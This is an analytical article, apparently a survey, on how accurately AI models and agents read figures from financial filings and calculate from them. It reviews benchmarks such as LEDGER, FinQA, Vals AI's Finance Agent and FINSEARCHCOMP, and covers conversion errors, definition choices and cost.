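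More capable models also make reading errors. In *Recognition Is Not Grounding*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models short excerpts from European annual reports in English, French and Greek. Eight general-purpose models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, identified the accounting concept behind a set of marked figures at least 97% of the time. They were then asked to find every figure in the same excerpts that expressed the concept. The models missed at least one figure in 27 to 42% of the groups of excerpts where they had recognized the concept.

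Each group has about eight correct figures, so if the misses are independent, these rates correspond to missing roughly 4 to 7% of the figures. That error rate is fairly low, but the missing figure may be last year's revenue, which is needed to calculate revenue growth. The researchers also turned off reasoning for the models they reached through an API, and Nandula's results suggest that leaving it on would have helped.

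An unfamiliar scale can also cause errors. Tata Consultancy Services reports its revenue in crores, an Indian unit of ten million. In Spörer's test, 12 of 20 models gave the company's 2022 revenue correctly, but Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 did not. Spörer suspects the unit caused the errors, although one question isn't enough to establish that. These models should be much more familiar with the thousands and millions used in US companies' statements.

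### How conversion damages tables

Sometimes the model correctly reads input text that contains an error. Suppose a row in a PDF is blank for 2020 and shows 45 for 2019 and 52 for 2018. If the conversion program drops the blank cell, the two numbers move one column to the left. The model will then report 45 for 2020, although the filing gives that figure for 2019.

Moslonka and colleagues converted the reports in LEDGER with DeepSeek-OCR-2, a model that turns images of pages into text, and checked how often this damaged the tables. Fifteen annotators compared about 1,150 of the converted tables with images of the original pages and judged 81.5% to be correctly aligned. The digits were nearly always right, and most problems were in the layout of complex tables. Three annotators graded each of 273 tables, and all three agreed on 87.2% of them, so the grading was fairly consistent.

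The share of wrong answers could be lower than 18.5%, because when one row of a table is shifted, the other rows can still be used, and the main financial statements have simpler layouts than many of the notes. The best model in LEDGER's tests found 91.4% of single values in text from the same conversion, so serious damage must have been less common where those values appear. A benchmark with more questions about the notes would probably be affected more.

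*ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) lists several layouts that cause this kind of damage. A system may attach values to the wrong column when one heading spans several columns, and it may lose the second half of a table that continues on the next page. Both layouts are common in 10-Ks, where "Year ended December 31" often sits above three columns and a long note can run over several pages.

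EDGAR's HTML files mark the rows and cells of each table, so a system that uses them avoids much of the guesswork. It can still lose a column when it turns the HTML into plain text, as happened in Equibles' copy of Amcor's filing.

### One value or thirty-one

LEDGER includes two tests in which the model receives an entire converted report, so it doesn't need to search. In the first, the model answers a question about one value by returning the value, its scale and its page in a fixed format. Moslonka and colleagues asked 10,000 such questions about 494 reports. In the second, the model must extract all 31 metrics from a report at once, for a total of 13,519 values. An answer must be within 0.05% of the labeled value, so rounding Amcor's sales of $12,467.5 million to $12.5 billion would count as an error.

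Each test has two scores. Recall is the number of correct values divided by the number of labels. Precision is the number of correct values divided by the number the model attempted, so a blank counts as a miss in recall but is left out of precision.

| Model | Recall, one value | Recall, all 31 | Precision, one value | Precision, all 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 91.4% | 77.2% | 93.5% | 85.7% |
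| Ministral-3-14B | 87.9% | 41.4% | 88.6% | 43.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 85.3% | 65.7% | 86.8% | 73.2% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 15.0% | 65.5% | 15.3% | 78.0% |

Dividing recall by precision gives the share of values that a model attempted. In the second test, Qwen3.6-27B attempted about 90% of the values, getting 77% of all the values right and 13% wrong. Ministral attempted 95% and got more than half of all the values wrong. An analyst could use Qwen's output after some checking and filling in, but would have to redo most of Ministral's.

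Nemotron's 15.0% comes from a systematic scale error. Moslonka and colleagues don't describe the error in detail, but such an error is easy to make because the format asks for the value and the scale separately. If a model writes Amcor's sales out in full, as 12,467,500,000, and then gives the scale as "millions", a program that multiplies the two will get about 12.5 quadrillion dollars. In the second test, a stricter output format suppressed the error and Nemotron's recall rose to 65.5%, so the model could evidently find many of the numbers in the first test too. The 15% score is still fair for a user who needs the right amount, but it understates how well the model reads filings.

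The second test looks much harder than the first, and Moslonka and colleagues conclude that skill at extracting one value doesn't carry over to extracting them all. This is clearly true of Ministral, which found about 8,800 correct values in the first test and about 5,600 in the second, although the second had more values to find.

The evidence is weaker for Qwen. The first test used only questions whose label matched a figure somewhere in the report, while the second also included about 3,500 labels that the first excluded. If Qwen again found 91.4% of the original 10,000 values, it needed to find only 37% of the extra ones to score 77.2% overall on the second test. The extra labels, some of which are probably wrong, could therefore account for its entire drop. Running both tests on the same 10,000 values would show whether they do.

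All four models are small, with 14 to 30 billion parameters. Their scores are a poor guide to the best systems available in late 2026, which should do better on both tests.

### When the output format causes the failure

A model can also fail because it has to write too much. In an extreme case, a different benchmark named *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) gave six models a form with 369 fields to fill in from each of seven 10-Ks and 10-Qs. The models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. None of the 42 attempts produced a valid form.

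That result is weak evidence of how well the models read. In 19 of the attempts, the model returned nothing. In another 20, the output had a stray comma before a closing bracket, which strict programs reject. Those 20 outputs may have contained many correct figures, but the benchmark scored them all as zero.

The length of the form seems to have mattered more than the length of the filing. The filings averaged 60 pages, and a completed form took about 24,400 tokens. The benchmark also includes credit agreements that average 137 pages but have only 13 fields to fill in. The OpenAI and Google models got 81 to 87% of those fields right. (Anthropic's models couldn't take part, because their PDF input was limited to 100 pages.)

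AI companies offer a mode that forces the output to follow a given structure by blocking every token that would break it. This mode should have prevented the stray commas, but the score on the 10-Ks and 10-Qs stayed at zero, and valid outputs across the whole benchmark fell from 107 to 77 out of 210. Part of the decline occurred because the companies' software rejected some structures as too complex. Where the software accepted the structure, some scores rose, such as GPT-5.2's on research papers (from 6% to 51%), and others fell, such as GPT-5's on credit agreements (from 87% to 70%).

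Zhang and colleagues found a related problem with long lists, which models often cut short. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages and 27.9% on those over 50. The researchers have an obvious interest in the result because they work for LlamaIndex, whose extraction product came first in the test, at 94.4% on the long documents. Still, the failure they describe is consistent with the one Ferguson and colleagues found.

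Asking for a few values at a time avoids most of these failures. Each request must include the filing again, but a system can store the processed filing and reuse it. In LEDGER's first test, this reuse cut input processing by a factor of about 21.

### Long filings and the position of the answer

A model can reuse its processing of a filing only if the filing comes before the question in the prompt, because everything after the first difference between prompts has to be processed again. In the 2023 tests by Islam and colleagues, this order was also far more accurate for whole filings. Both models in that comparison are long obsolete, and the gap is very likely much smaller today. Putting the filing first is still the sensible default because it reduces processing when several questions concern the same filing.

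Current models have context windows of up to a million tokens, about eight times the length of the average report in LEDGER, so a whole 10-K normally fits. Accuracy still tends to fall as the input gets longer. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on inputs of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and found a median drop of 10.4 points, though one model showed no drop. *ATLAS* (2026) also tested 26 models and found that each doubling of the input from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens lowered accuracy by about the same amount for most models. Beyond 128,000 tokens, the models' results diverged sharply. Reasoning models did better on average at every length.

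Irrelevant pages reduce accuracy less than missing ones do. *Locating Failure in Multi-Page Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* (2026) tested small models that read images of pages. When irrelevant pages were added to all the necessary ones, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B gradually fell from 54.4% to 43.2%. In another test, removing a single necessary page cut accuracy from 39.2% to 18.5% or less. These results favour giving a model too many pages over relying on a search that may miss the right one.

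It is less clear whether the position of the answer matters. Earlier research found that models use information in the middle of a long text less reliably than information near either end, an effect known as "lost in the middle". This could be a problem for 10-Ks because the financial statements are often near the middle. In Amcor's 10-K, for example, they are on pages 48 to 52 of 121.

*PersonaMem-v3* (2026) still found a dip in performance in the middle of personal histories of around 400,000 tokens or more. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) found no dip when Claude was asked for facts with unique identifiers, even when the facts filled 97.5% of the context window. The type of task probably explains much of the difference. A question about a 10-K falls between the two, because the company, year and item normally identify a single figure, but the filing contains many similar ones.

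Further training on long texts also reduces the effect. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) followed one model, Hunyuan-A13B, through such training. At first the model was weakest on facts 30 to 80% of the way through a text, a range that would include Amcor's statements, but this weakness shrank as training continued. For a single labelled figure in a filing of ordinary length, position is probably a minor concern with a current model.

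Few studies have directly tested the strongest 2026 models on whole 10-Ks. Chi and colleagues gave an unnamed "frontier" model the full filing for 143 FinanceBench questions, and a model acting as grader judged only 64 answers (44.8%) fully correct. GPT-4-Turbo scored 79% on nearly the same questions in 2023, when people graded the answers and accepted valid alternatives. A newer model is unlikely to perform so much worse, so most of the difference probably comes from the grading. Chi and colleagues also used the result to argue for their own search system. Qwen3.6-27B's 91.4% on LEDGER is better evidence and suggests the strongest models can copy a single value from a whole report well over 90% of the time.

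Questions that need several figures from different places are harder. *Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026) measures how widely the evidence for a question is scattered, using 6,550 questions about texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens from many fields. Its measure, dispersion, is the share of the irrelevant text that lies between the first and last pieces of evidence. In a 121-page filing, a question that needs pages 48 and 50 has a dispersion of about 1%, and one that needs pages 10 and 110 has about 83%.

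As the texts got longer, accuracy stayed fairly stable when the evidence was all in one area but fell sharply when it was widely scattered. All four models tested, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, showed this pattern. Models should therefore handle a ratio of two lines from neighbouring financial statements fairly well even in a long filing, but they are more likely to make a mistake before starting the arithmetic when a calculation combines an early table in the MD&A with a note near the end.

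## Calculating from the extracted figures

Many benchmark questions ask for a number that the filing doesn't print, such as how many days Amcor's customers took to pay in fiscal 2020. The usual measure is receivables divided by sales, times 365. To calculate it, a system has to choose a definition, find each input, check that the periods and units match, do the arithmetic, and round the result.

The choice of definition alone can change the answer. With year-end receivables, the result is 1,615.9 / 12,467.5 × 365 = 47.3 days. With the average of the opening and closing balances, it is 1,740.1 / 12,467.5 × 365 = 50.9 days. *FinanceQA* (Mateega, Georgescu and Tang, 2025) requires the average for a similar measure, the time a company takes to pay its suppliers. A balance describes one day, while costs build up over the whole year, so the average is a fairer match. But many analysts use the closing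 balance, so a question that doesn't specify which balance to use has two defensible answers.

### FinQA's answer programs

*FINQA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way to check some of these steps separately. Its annotators wrote an answer and a short program for each question. The programs use ten operations. Six work on numbers (add, subtract, multiply, divide, raise to a power, and test which of two is greater), and four take the maximum, minimum, sum or average of a table row. Of the programs, 59% have one step, 33% have two and 8% have more.

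One question concerns the change in shares vested at Garmin, which makes navigation devices, from 2005 to 2006. Its program has three steps, where #0 and #1 stand for the results of the first two:

1. divide(9413, 20.01) = 470.4
2. divide(8249, 9.48) = 870.1
3. subtract(#0, #1) = −399.7

A reviewer can check the numbers in the program against the page, and the operations against the intended definition. A computer runs the program, so the arithmetic is correct.

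The calculation can still be poor. This program divides the value of the shares that vested in a year by the average value of the options that Garmin granted in the same year. Options usually vest over several years, so Garmin had probably granted many of the vested ones earlier, at other values. The result, which is the gold answer, is therefore a doubtful count of shares.

Chen and colleagues scored systems in two ways. Execution accuracy counts correct final answers. It overstates performance because a wrong program can produce the right answer by luck, most easily when the answer is yes or no. Program accuracy counts programs that are mathematically equivalent to the annotator's once the numbers are replaced with symbols. It marks some valid programs wrong, such as one that adds up the parts of a total when the annotator copied the total directly from the table. Two outside finance professionals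 averaged 91.2% execution accuracy and 87.5% program accuracy.

### The wrong denominator

A question about the health insurer Centene in Vals AI's *Finance Agent* (2026) shows how much an answer can depend on one input. This was the second version of the benchmark, which version 2.1 has since replaced. The question is whether Centene had to pay policyholders a rebate for 2025 or 2020, which year it came closer to owing one, and what its medical loss ratio was in each year.

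The medical loss ratio is the share of premiums that an insurer spends on medical care. US rules set a minimum of 80% or 85%, depending on the type of plan, and an insurer that spends less has to return money. The right denominator is therefore premium revenue, but Centene also reports a slightly larger line, "premium and service revenues". In millions of dollars, the two versions are:

| Denominator | 2025 | 2020 |
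|---|---|---|
| Premium revenue | 157,702 / 171,556 = 91.92% | 86,264 / 100,055 = 86.22% |
| Premium and service revenue | 157,702 / 174,581 = 90.33% | 86,264 / 103,800 = 83.11% |

With the wrong denominator, the 2020 ratio drops below 85%. A system that made this mistake could divide correctly and still report that Centene owed a rebate.

The 2025 inputs match Centene's *Consolidated Statements of Operations*, and *Centene posts $6.7B loss in 2025*, from Becker's Payer Issues, also gives a ratio of 91.9%. The 2020 inputs come from a model's answer that Vals AI published as an example and that passed all of its checks.

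The mistake is easy to make because the two revenue lines are only one row apart, and Centene's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) lists the larger one, $174.6 billion, among the company's headline figures. Centene also calls the ratio its "health benefits ratio", so a search for "medical loss ratio" may miss the definition. Using total revenue would be even worse, because it includes premium taxes. It gives a ratio of 81.0% for 2025, below 85% even though medical costs were unusually high that year.

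The correct company-wide ratio doesn't settle whether Centene owed rebates, because the minimums apply to plans in individual states, and 83.11% would be enough for the plans with an 80% minimum. The published answer is that no rebate was due "on a consolidated basis", with a note that Centene had recorded liabilities of $238 million at the end of 2020 and $294 million at the end of 2025 for plans below the minimum under the Affordable Care Act. An analyst would have good reason to answer "yes, for some plans".

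The example also shows why rounding should come last. The ratios for the two years differ by 5.71 percentage points, but subtracting the rounded percentages in the table gives 5.70. *BigFinanceBench* required the people who wrote its reference answers to carry unrounded values through the calculation and round only the final figure.

### How errors compound

The two Centene ratios need four inputs, and small error rates add up across inputs as they do across the eight steps of answering a question. If a system reads each input correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, it reads all *n* correctly with probability *pⁿ*. With *p* = 0.93, roughly the precision of the best model in LEDGER's single-value test, the probability of reading every input correctly is 0.86 for two inputs and 0.75 for four. For a system to get all four right 95% of the time, it would need to read each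 one correctly 98.7% of the time.

Here too, the errors are unlikely to be independent. A system that opens the wrong year's filing or misreads the scale of a table will probably get every input wrong at once. When errors cluster on the same questions, more questions have no errors. If each of four inputs is right 93% of the time, the chance that all four are right ranges from 72%, if no two errors ever fall on the same question, to 93%, if the errors always occur together. The 75% from the formula is near the low end of that range.

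Errors in the inputs can also cancel out. A system that read both medical costs and premiums as thousands instead of millions would still report the correct ratio of 91.92%.

Clustering also matters for benchmarks that award marks for many separate steps. *DeepFinance* (Hahn, Shibata and colleagues, 2026) graded AI agents on 21 long investment banking and private equity tasks, with an average of 84 checks per task. An agent that gets one earnings figure wrong can then miscalculate how much the company can borrow, its fees, its valuation and the investors' returns, and fail a check on each. Hahn and colleagues therefore warn against treating the number of failed checks as the number of separate mistakes.

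### Arithmetic errors and input errors

The best evidence on where calculations now fail comes from Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FinDeepIndicator*. Their 3,350 questions ask for financial and economic indicators, such as IBM's lowest ratio of liabilities to assets from 2019 to 2021. The agents had to find the data on the web and could use Python, a programming language, for the arithmetic. Yang and colleagues took 100 failed answers from each of three agents, based on Qwen3.6-Max, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and identified the first error in each:

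| First error | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Wrong data retrieved | 50.1% |
| Necessary data missing | 19.8% |
| Wrong period | 10.2% |
| Wrong unit conversion | 7.6% |
| Wrong or partly wrong formula | 8.6% |
| Arithmetic | 2.7% |
| Wrong quantity reported as the answer | 1.0% |

The first four rows, all problems with the data, add up to 87.7%. Counting only the first error hides some arithmetic mistakes, because an agent that started with a wrong figure and later miscalculated is counted under data.

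A second test avoids this problem. When Yang and colleagues supplied the formula and the data, accuracy on company fundamentals and economic statistics was generally above 80% and often close to 100%. In the full task, even the best agent got only about 40% of all final answers right. Indicators based on share prices stayed difficult even with the data supplied, since many need calculations over a moving window of days. Questions about 10-Ks rarely involve such calculations.

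*BigFinanceBench* provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Its ten agents could also run Python. In the runs where an agent earned full marks for finding the figures and defining the measure, nine of the ten models earned between 84.1% and 87.6% of the points for calculation. The models differed much more in how often they earned those full marks. Missing the remaining 12 to 16% is a large loss for agents with the right inputs, but not all of those points were for arithmetic. The benchmark classifies each check by its opening verb, and "adjusts" and "estimates" count as calculation along with "adds" and "divides". The runs with full marks may also come disproportionately from easier questions.

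Hahn and colleagues also saw agents calculate correctly from wrong or incomplete figures when working with deal documents, which include spreadsheets, emails and contracts as well as financial reports. In a lending task, agents correctly calculated how much a company could borrow, but from the wrong earnings subtotal. In another task, agents correctly applied a drug royalty's payment caps and milestone rules, but to a forecast that left out a sales channel. Hahn and colleagues say this happens often but don't give a count.

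Arithmetic errors are more prominent in *FINCHAIN* (Xie, Orel and colleagues, 2025). Its questions are synthetic and supply every input, so a model can't fail by finding the wrong figure. Models are prompted for a step-by-step solution and aren't offered a calculator. On a sample of 200 questions, GPT-5-mini made 15 computational errors and 19 conceptual ones, while DeepSeek v3.2 made 36 and 17.

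A model can make a conceptual error even when its arithmetic is correct. In one example, an investor has a $60,427 portfolio with $47,408 in one asset, and wants to rebalance to raise that asset's share to 80%. GPT-5-mini solved 47,408 + *x* = 0.8 × (60,427 + *x*) and got $4,668. That equation would be right if the investor were adding new money, but rebalancing only moves money within the portfolio, so the total stays the same and the answer should be about $934.

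The count of computational errors may be too high. In the example that Xie and colleagues print, GPT-5-mini calculates 3,592,610.3 × 1.8632 = 6,693,751.51. They mark this as an incorrect multiplication and give the correct total as about 6.68 million, but the multiplication is correct. Rounding the factor to 1.86 gives 6.68 million, so the difference probably comes from rounding in the answer key. The difference is also only 0.2%, well within the benchmark's 5% tolerance.

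The drop in arithmetic errors from a large share of failures to 2.7% may not be due to Python, because the tests used different models and questions, and only one of them allowed input errors. None of these studies gave the same model the same figures with and without a calculator. Yang and colleagues found that agents generally did better than models that had a single web search, but the agents had both Python and repeated searches, so the comparison doesn't show how much each helped.

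Vals AI reports that the calculator is the most-used tool for most frontier models. A calculator isn't enough by itself, because the model still has to choose what to enter. On one question that required a valuation model, the small GPT 5.4 Nano spent 27 turns using the calculator, one operation at a time. Its final numbers were close to the expected ones but failed most of the checks.

### Measures that companies define for themselves

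Definitions matter most for adjusted measures. EBITDA is earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization (the gradual write-off of assets). Adjusted EBITDA also leaves out items that management or an analyst considers unrepresentative, such as restructuring costs. US accounting rules (GAAP) don't define either measure, so companies calculate them differently. Centene warns in its *Form 10-K* (2026) that its adjusted figures may not be comparable with other companies' figures of the same name.

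Adjustments to GAAP earnings can turn a loss into a profit. Centene lost $6,674 million in 2025 under GAAP, but its adjusted net earnings were a profit of $1,028 million. Most of the difference is a $6,723 million write-down of goodwill, the premium it paid when buying other businesses. The question "What were Centene's 2025 earnings?" could therefore have either figure as its answer.

*BigFinanceBench* has an example in which earnings before interest and taxes (EBIT) can be calculated in three ways. Dayforce, a software company, had EBIT of $104.1 million in 2024 under GAAP. Management's adjusted figure was $410.5 million, after adding back $156.6 million of share-based pay, $120.0 million of amortization and $29.8 million of other items. The question is how far the adjusted figure is overstated if capitalized software development, which the company records as an asset instead of charging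 against profit at once, is "a real cost". Subtracting the year's $90.1 million of these costs leaves $320.4 million. All three figures are legitimate, and the last is the correct one only because of the assumption in the question.

Without such an assumption, a wrong answer is hard to interpret. Mateega and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-4o and o1, all now very old. All four failed the question "What is the adjusted EBITDA during the year ending 2024?", even with the relevant parts of the 10-K in the prompt. Mateega and colleagues say the models missed one or two adjustments, and argue that an analyst should add back the cost of operating leases because leases resemble debt. Many analysts would not add that cost back, and would call the version without rent EBITDAR. Some of the failures may therefore be disagreements about the definition.

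*BigFinanceBench* requires each question to state any assumption that isn't obvious, so that experts using any legitimate method would reach the same figure. Vals AI also requires a single correct answer, but expects models to know each industry's conventions, such as adding exploration costs back to the EBITDA of oil and gas companies, without being told. This is closer to an analyst's job, where a manager rarely spells out the formula. But a model that doesn't know the convention gets the same zero as one that can't find the exploration costs.

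## Agents that search EDGAR for themselves

The main benchmark for agents that must find the filings themselves is Finance Agent, which the evaluation company Vals AI has run since 2025.

Bigeard, Krishnan and Wu (2025), in *Finance Agent Benchmark*, gave the agents in the first version four tools:

1. EDGAR search takes keywords, form types, company identifiers and a range of dates. It returns a list of matching filings, but not their text.
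2. Web search returns up to ten Google results, each with a title, a link and a short extract.
3. A parser downloads a web page, removes the formatting and saves the text under a name that the agent chooses.
4. A retrieval tool puts a saved document, or part of one, into a prompt that the agent has written, and sends this prompt to the same model.

After each call, the agent gets the result or an error message and chooses its next step. The fourth tool keeps long filings out of the main conversation, which receives only the replies. This saves a lot of space, but the only context the model has for the balance sheet is the agent's prompt. If the agent requests "2020 receivables" without the units, it may get back a bare number and have to guess the scale. The parser can also lose a table's column structure when it converts EDGAR's HTML to plain text.

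### One question, two filings

Vals AI illustrates the process with a question about Netflix: by what percentage did the number of its own shares that it bought back change between the fourth quarter of 2023 and the fourth quarter of 2024? Companies don't file a separate quarterly report for the fourth quarter, but the 10-K has a table of share purchases in the last three months of the year. Each 10-K covers only its own year's purchases, so the agent needs two of them, filed in January 2024 and January 2025. The tables show:

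| Month | Shares bought, 2023 | Shares bought, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| October | 287,360 | 519,883 |
| November | 2,708,477 | 457,732 |
| December | 2,481,771 | 188,212 |
| Total | 5,477,608 | 1,165,827 |

The change is (1,165,827 − 5,477,608) / 5,477,608 = −78.7%, and the gold answer is a decrease of 79%. The expert who wrote the question worked the same way, searching EDGAR by ticker, picking out the two 10-Ks, finding the purchases table in each, adding up the months, and calculating the change. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did roughly the same, using an EDGAR search and then the parser and the retrieval tool.

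The model's answer, which Vals AI publishes, has the right totals and percentage but wrongly attributes the decline in shares bought largely to higher share prices. Based on the average prices in the same tables, most of the decline came from lower spending. Netflix spent about $2.50 billion on its shares in the last quarter of 2023 and $0.91 billion a year later. If it had spent $2.50 billion again at the higher prices, it would have bought about 3.2 million shares, a fall of only 42%. The answer still got full marks because the gold answer contains only the share counts and the percentage.

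### The first version

Finance experts from banks, hedge funds and private equity firms wrote the 537 questions of the first version, mainly about documents from 2024 or later. A second expert checked each question. They fall into nine categories:

| Category | Questions | What an agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative retrieval | 102 | Find a number |
| Qualitative retrieval | 97 | Find or summarize a description |
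| Numerical reasoning | 83 | Calculate from a few numbers |
| Beat or miss | 69 | Compare results with management's forecasts |
| Financial modeling | 47 | Make a more complex calculation that requires expertise |
| Adjustments | 43 | Reconcile accounting figures with adjusted ones |
| Market analysis | 34 | Compare companies or explain market changes |
| Trends | 33 | Follow a company's figures over time |
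| Complex retrieval | 29 | Combine several documents |

The first category is the closest to the questions in FinanceBench or LEDGER, though the agent still has to find the document. In the printed example, the agent must give Salesforce's revenue for the quarter that ended on December 31, 2024. Salesforce's fiscal year ends on January 31, so it had no such quarter. The intended quarter is presumably the one that ended a month later, and an agent has to guess this or reject the premise.

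With each category weighted equally, OpenAI's o3 had the highest average, 46.8%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning at 45.9%. When Bigeard and colleagues weighted every question equally instead, Claude scored slightly higher, 52.0% to 51.4%, because more than half of the questions are in the three easiest categories. Both gaps are too small to show which model was better.

The experts took an average of 16.8 minutes per question, at a cost of $25.66, while o3 took 3.1 minutes and cost $3.79. The experts' time excludes writing and reviewing the questions. Their answers served as the key, so they have no accuracy score of their own, and the comparison does not measure how far o3 fell short of a typical analyst. If someone has to redo the work to find the half of o3's answers that are wrong, most of the saving disappears.

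Bigeard and colleagues also recorded how the models used their tools. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took an average of 12.1 turns, while Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest models, took only 3.5. Llama sometimes tried to extract information from documents it had never saved. GPT-4o Mini made the most calls, 24.8 per question, but it often repeated a failed call without changing anything, and it scored 10.8%. On a question about the contractual obligations of the aerospace company RTX, o1 used the right sequence of tools but answered incorrectly, while Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly with very few calls.

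They conclude that models that explore more tend to do better. This holds across models, but more searching doesn't necessarily improve an answer. In *FinRetrieval*, a test of agents that query a financial database, Kim and Huang (2026) found the opposite pattern within one model. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 3.5 database calls when its answer was right and 5.5 when it was wrong, because it kept searching when its first search failed. A long run can therefore reflect either a model's tendency to search more or a hard question.

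### Harder questions in version 2

Vals AI revised the benchmark early in 2026 (version 1.1) and then largely rebuilt it. Version 2, released on May 12, 2026 according to Vals AI's *News* (2026), has 927 questions. Of these, 27 are public, 450 are available under licence, and the remaining 450 are used for the published scores. The agents got two more tools, a calculator and a source of share prices, and a two-hour limit per question. Each model answers every question three times, and its score is the average.

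The questions are meant for an investment banking analyst in the second or third year, and they usually combine several filings. One asks for the difference between Home Depot and Lowe's in how many days' worth of inventory they held in fiscal 2024. Vals AI replaced the old categories for simple retrieval with ones closer to an analyst's workflow. By October 29, 2026, the best scores in each were:

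| Category | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings analysis | Gemini 4 Argon | 84.8% |
| General qualitative | Muse Spark 1.3 Max | 83.4% |
| General quantitative | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.8% |
| Market analysis | Gemini 4 Argon | 79.7% |
| Disclosure analysis | Gemini 4 Argon | 74.5% |
| Adjustments | Gemini 4 Argon | 60.5% |
| Comparables (valuing a company against its peers) | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.0% |
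| Precedents (prices paid in past takeovers) | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% |
| Financial modeling | Muse Spark 1.2 | 34.5% |

Gemini 4 Argon had the best overall score, 65.40%. The best scores in the nine categories average 66.8%, so if the categories are weighted equally, choosing the best model for each one would add only about a point and a half. The models have much the same weaknesses, mostly in tasks that go well beyond looking up figures. General quantitative questions, which ask for reported figures and simple ratios, are the most like questions about a single 10-K. The best score on them was about 16 points higher than the best overall score.

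The scores include partial credit for incomplete answers. The best model's share of perfect answers is considerably lower. Vals AI reports it as 50.88% in one place and 55.79% in another.

### Why the versions don't form a trend

The best published scores were 46.8% in 2025, 64.37% in June 2026 (version 1.1), 65.40% in October (version 2) and 69.47% in November (version 2.1). The small rise from June to October understates progress because the two scores come from different versions. Claude Opus 4.7, which led version 1.1 in June, scored only 51.51% on version 2, about 14 points below the best score in October.

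Scores of the same model on two versions show how much the test itself has changed:

| Model | Earlier version | Later version | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20.0% (v1) | 8.06% (v1.1) | −11.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.37% (v1.1) | 51.51% (v2) | −12.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.60% (v1.1) | 42.55% (v2) | −5.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 52.30% (v1.1) | 28.49% (v2) | −23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.59% (v2) | 67.85% (v2.1) | +9.3 |
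| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.48% (v2) | 65.43% (v2.1) | +12.0 |
| Muse Spark Open | 61.34% (v2) | 60.66% (v2.1) | −0.7 |

For version 1.1, Vals AI had finance experts recheck the data and replaced relative dates such as "last three quarters" with exact ones. It also switched to another search engine, rewrote parts of the prompt, upgraded the judge model, and required agents to submit answers through a special tool. Clearer questions should make the test easier, so GPT-4o's drop probably comes from the other changes. (The first paper scored all 537 questions and the later leaderboard only 337 of them, but models' scores on the two parts of the dataset were almost perfectly correlated.)

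Version 2 introduced harder questions, stricter numerical tolerances and new rules for partial credit. Scores dropped by 5 to almost 24 points from version 1.1, so subtracting a constant from old scores won't convert them.

Nearly all scores rose again with version 2.1. Of the 38 highest-ranked models in Vals AI's results of November 19, 2026, 24 also have a score on version 2. All but one of these did better on version 2.1, with a median gain of about 7 points. The current leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 69.47% on version 2.1, more than 10 points above the 58.88% that Claude Fable 5.1 got on version 2. If Fable 5.1 had gained the typical 7 points from the change of version, Fable 5.2's improvement over it would be about 4 points.

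### Cost and time

In 2025, accuracy rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the cost, with little to gain beyond about a dollar per question. On version 2.1, the relationship is much looser:

| Model | Developer | Accuracy | Cost per question | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 69.47% | $4.83 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 67.85% | $8.91 | 33 minutes |
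| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | 67.54% | $0.18 | 5 minutes |
| Muse Ember | Meta | 63.83% | $0.06 | 1.5 minutes |
| Hy4 Flash | Tencent | 60.81% | $0.05 | 6 minutes |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 60.75% | $7.98 | 38 minutes |

Inkling 2 Small scores within two points of the leader at about a twenty-seventh of the cost. Hy4 Flash matches GPT-6.2 Astra, which costs about 160 times as much. Version 2 has 450 test questions, so a score near 65% has a margin of error of about 4 points either way. The difference between two models is more certain when they answer the same questions, but the top dozen models on the leaderboard are still too close to rank reliably.

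If the two-point gap is real and a point means one question in a hundred, Fable 5.2 answers about 1.9 more questions per hundred correctly than Inkling and costs $4.65 more per question, or roughly $240 for each additional correct answer. The experts in the first version cost about $26 per question, but their questions were easier. A firm that plans to have people check the answers anyway would probably do better to use the cheaper model and spend the difference on checking.

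Agents also process far more text than one filing contains. Fable 5.2 uses about 518,000 tokens per question, the length of four average annual reports, and Muse Spark Open uses 6.8 million. Some of this is probably the same text reprocessed at each turn. For a question that needs one labeled figure from a known 10-K, giving the model the whole filing would use far fewer tokens.

### Looking up old figures on the open web

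*FINSEARCHCOMP*, by Hu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), tests a wider kind of search, with 635 questions about companies, markets and economic statistics. Of these, 337 are in a global set and 298 are about Greater China. Seventy finance experts worked on the questions and answers. The three tasks are finding current prices, looking up simple historical data, and combining many data points in historical investigations.

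The simple lookups are the most relevant to 10-Ks. One asks for Starbucks' total assets on September 27, 2020, which were $29,374.5 million. Hu and colleagues tested AI products, including chatbots on the companies' own websites, in August 2025. These are the accuracies on the 119 simple lookups in the global set:

| System | With search | Without search |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 73.3% | – |
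| Grok 4 | 68.1% | – |
| GPT-5-Thinking | 67.2% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (through its API) | 47.1% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.3% | 14.3% |

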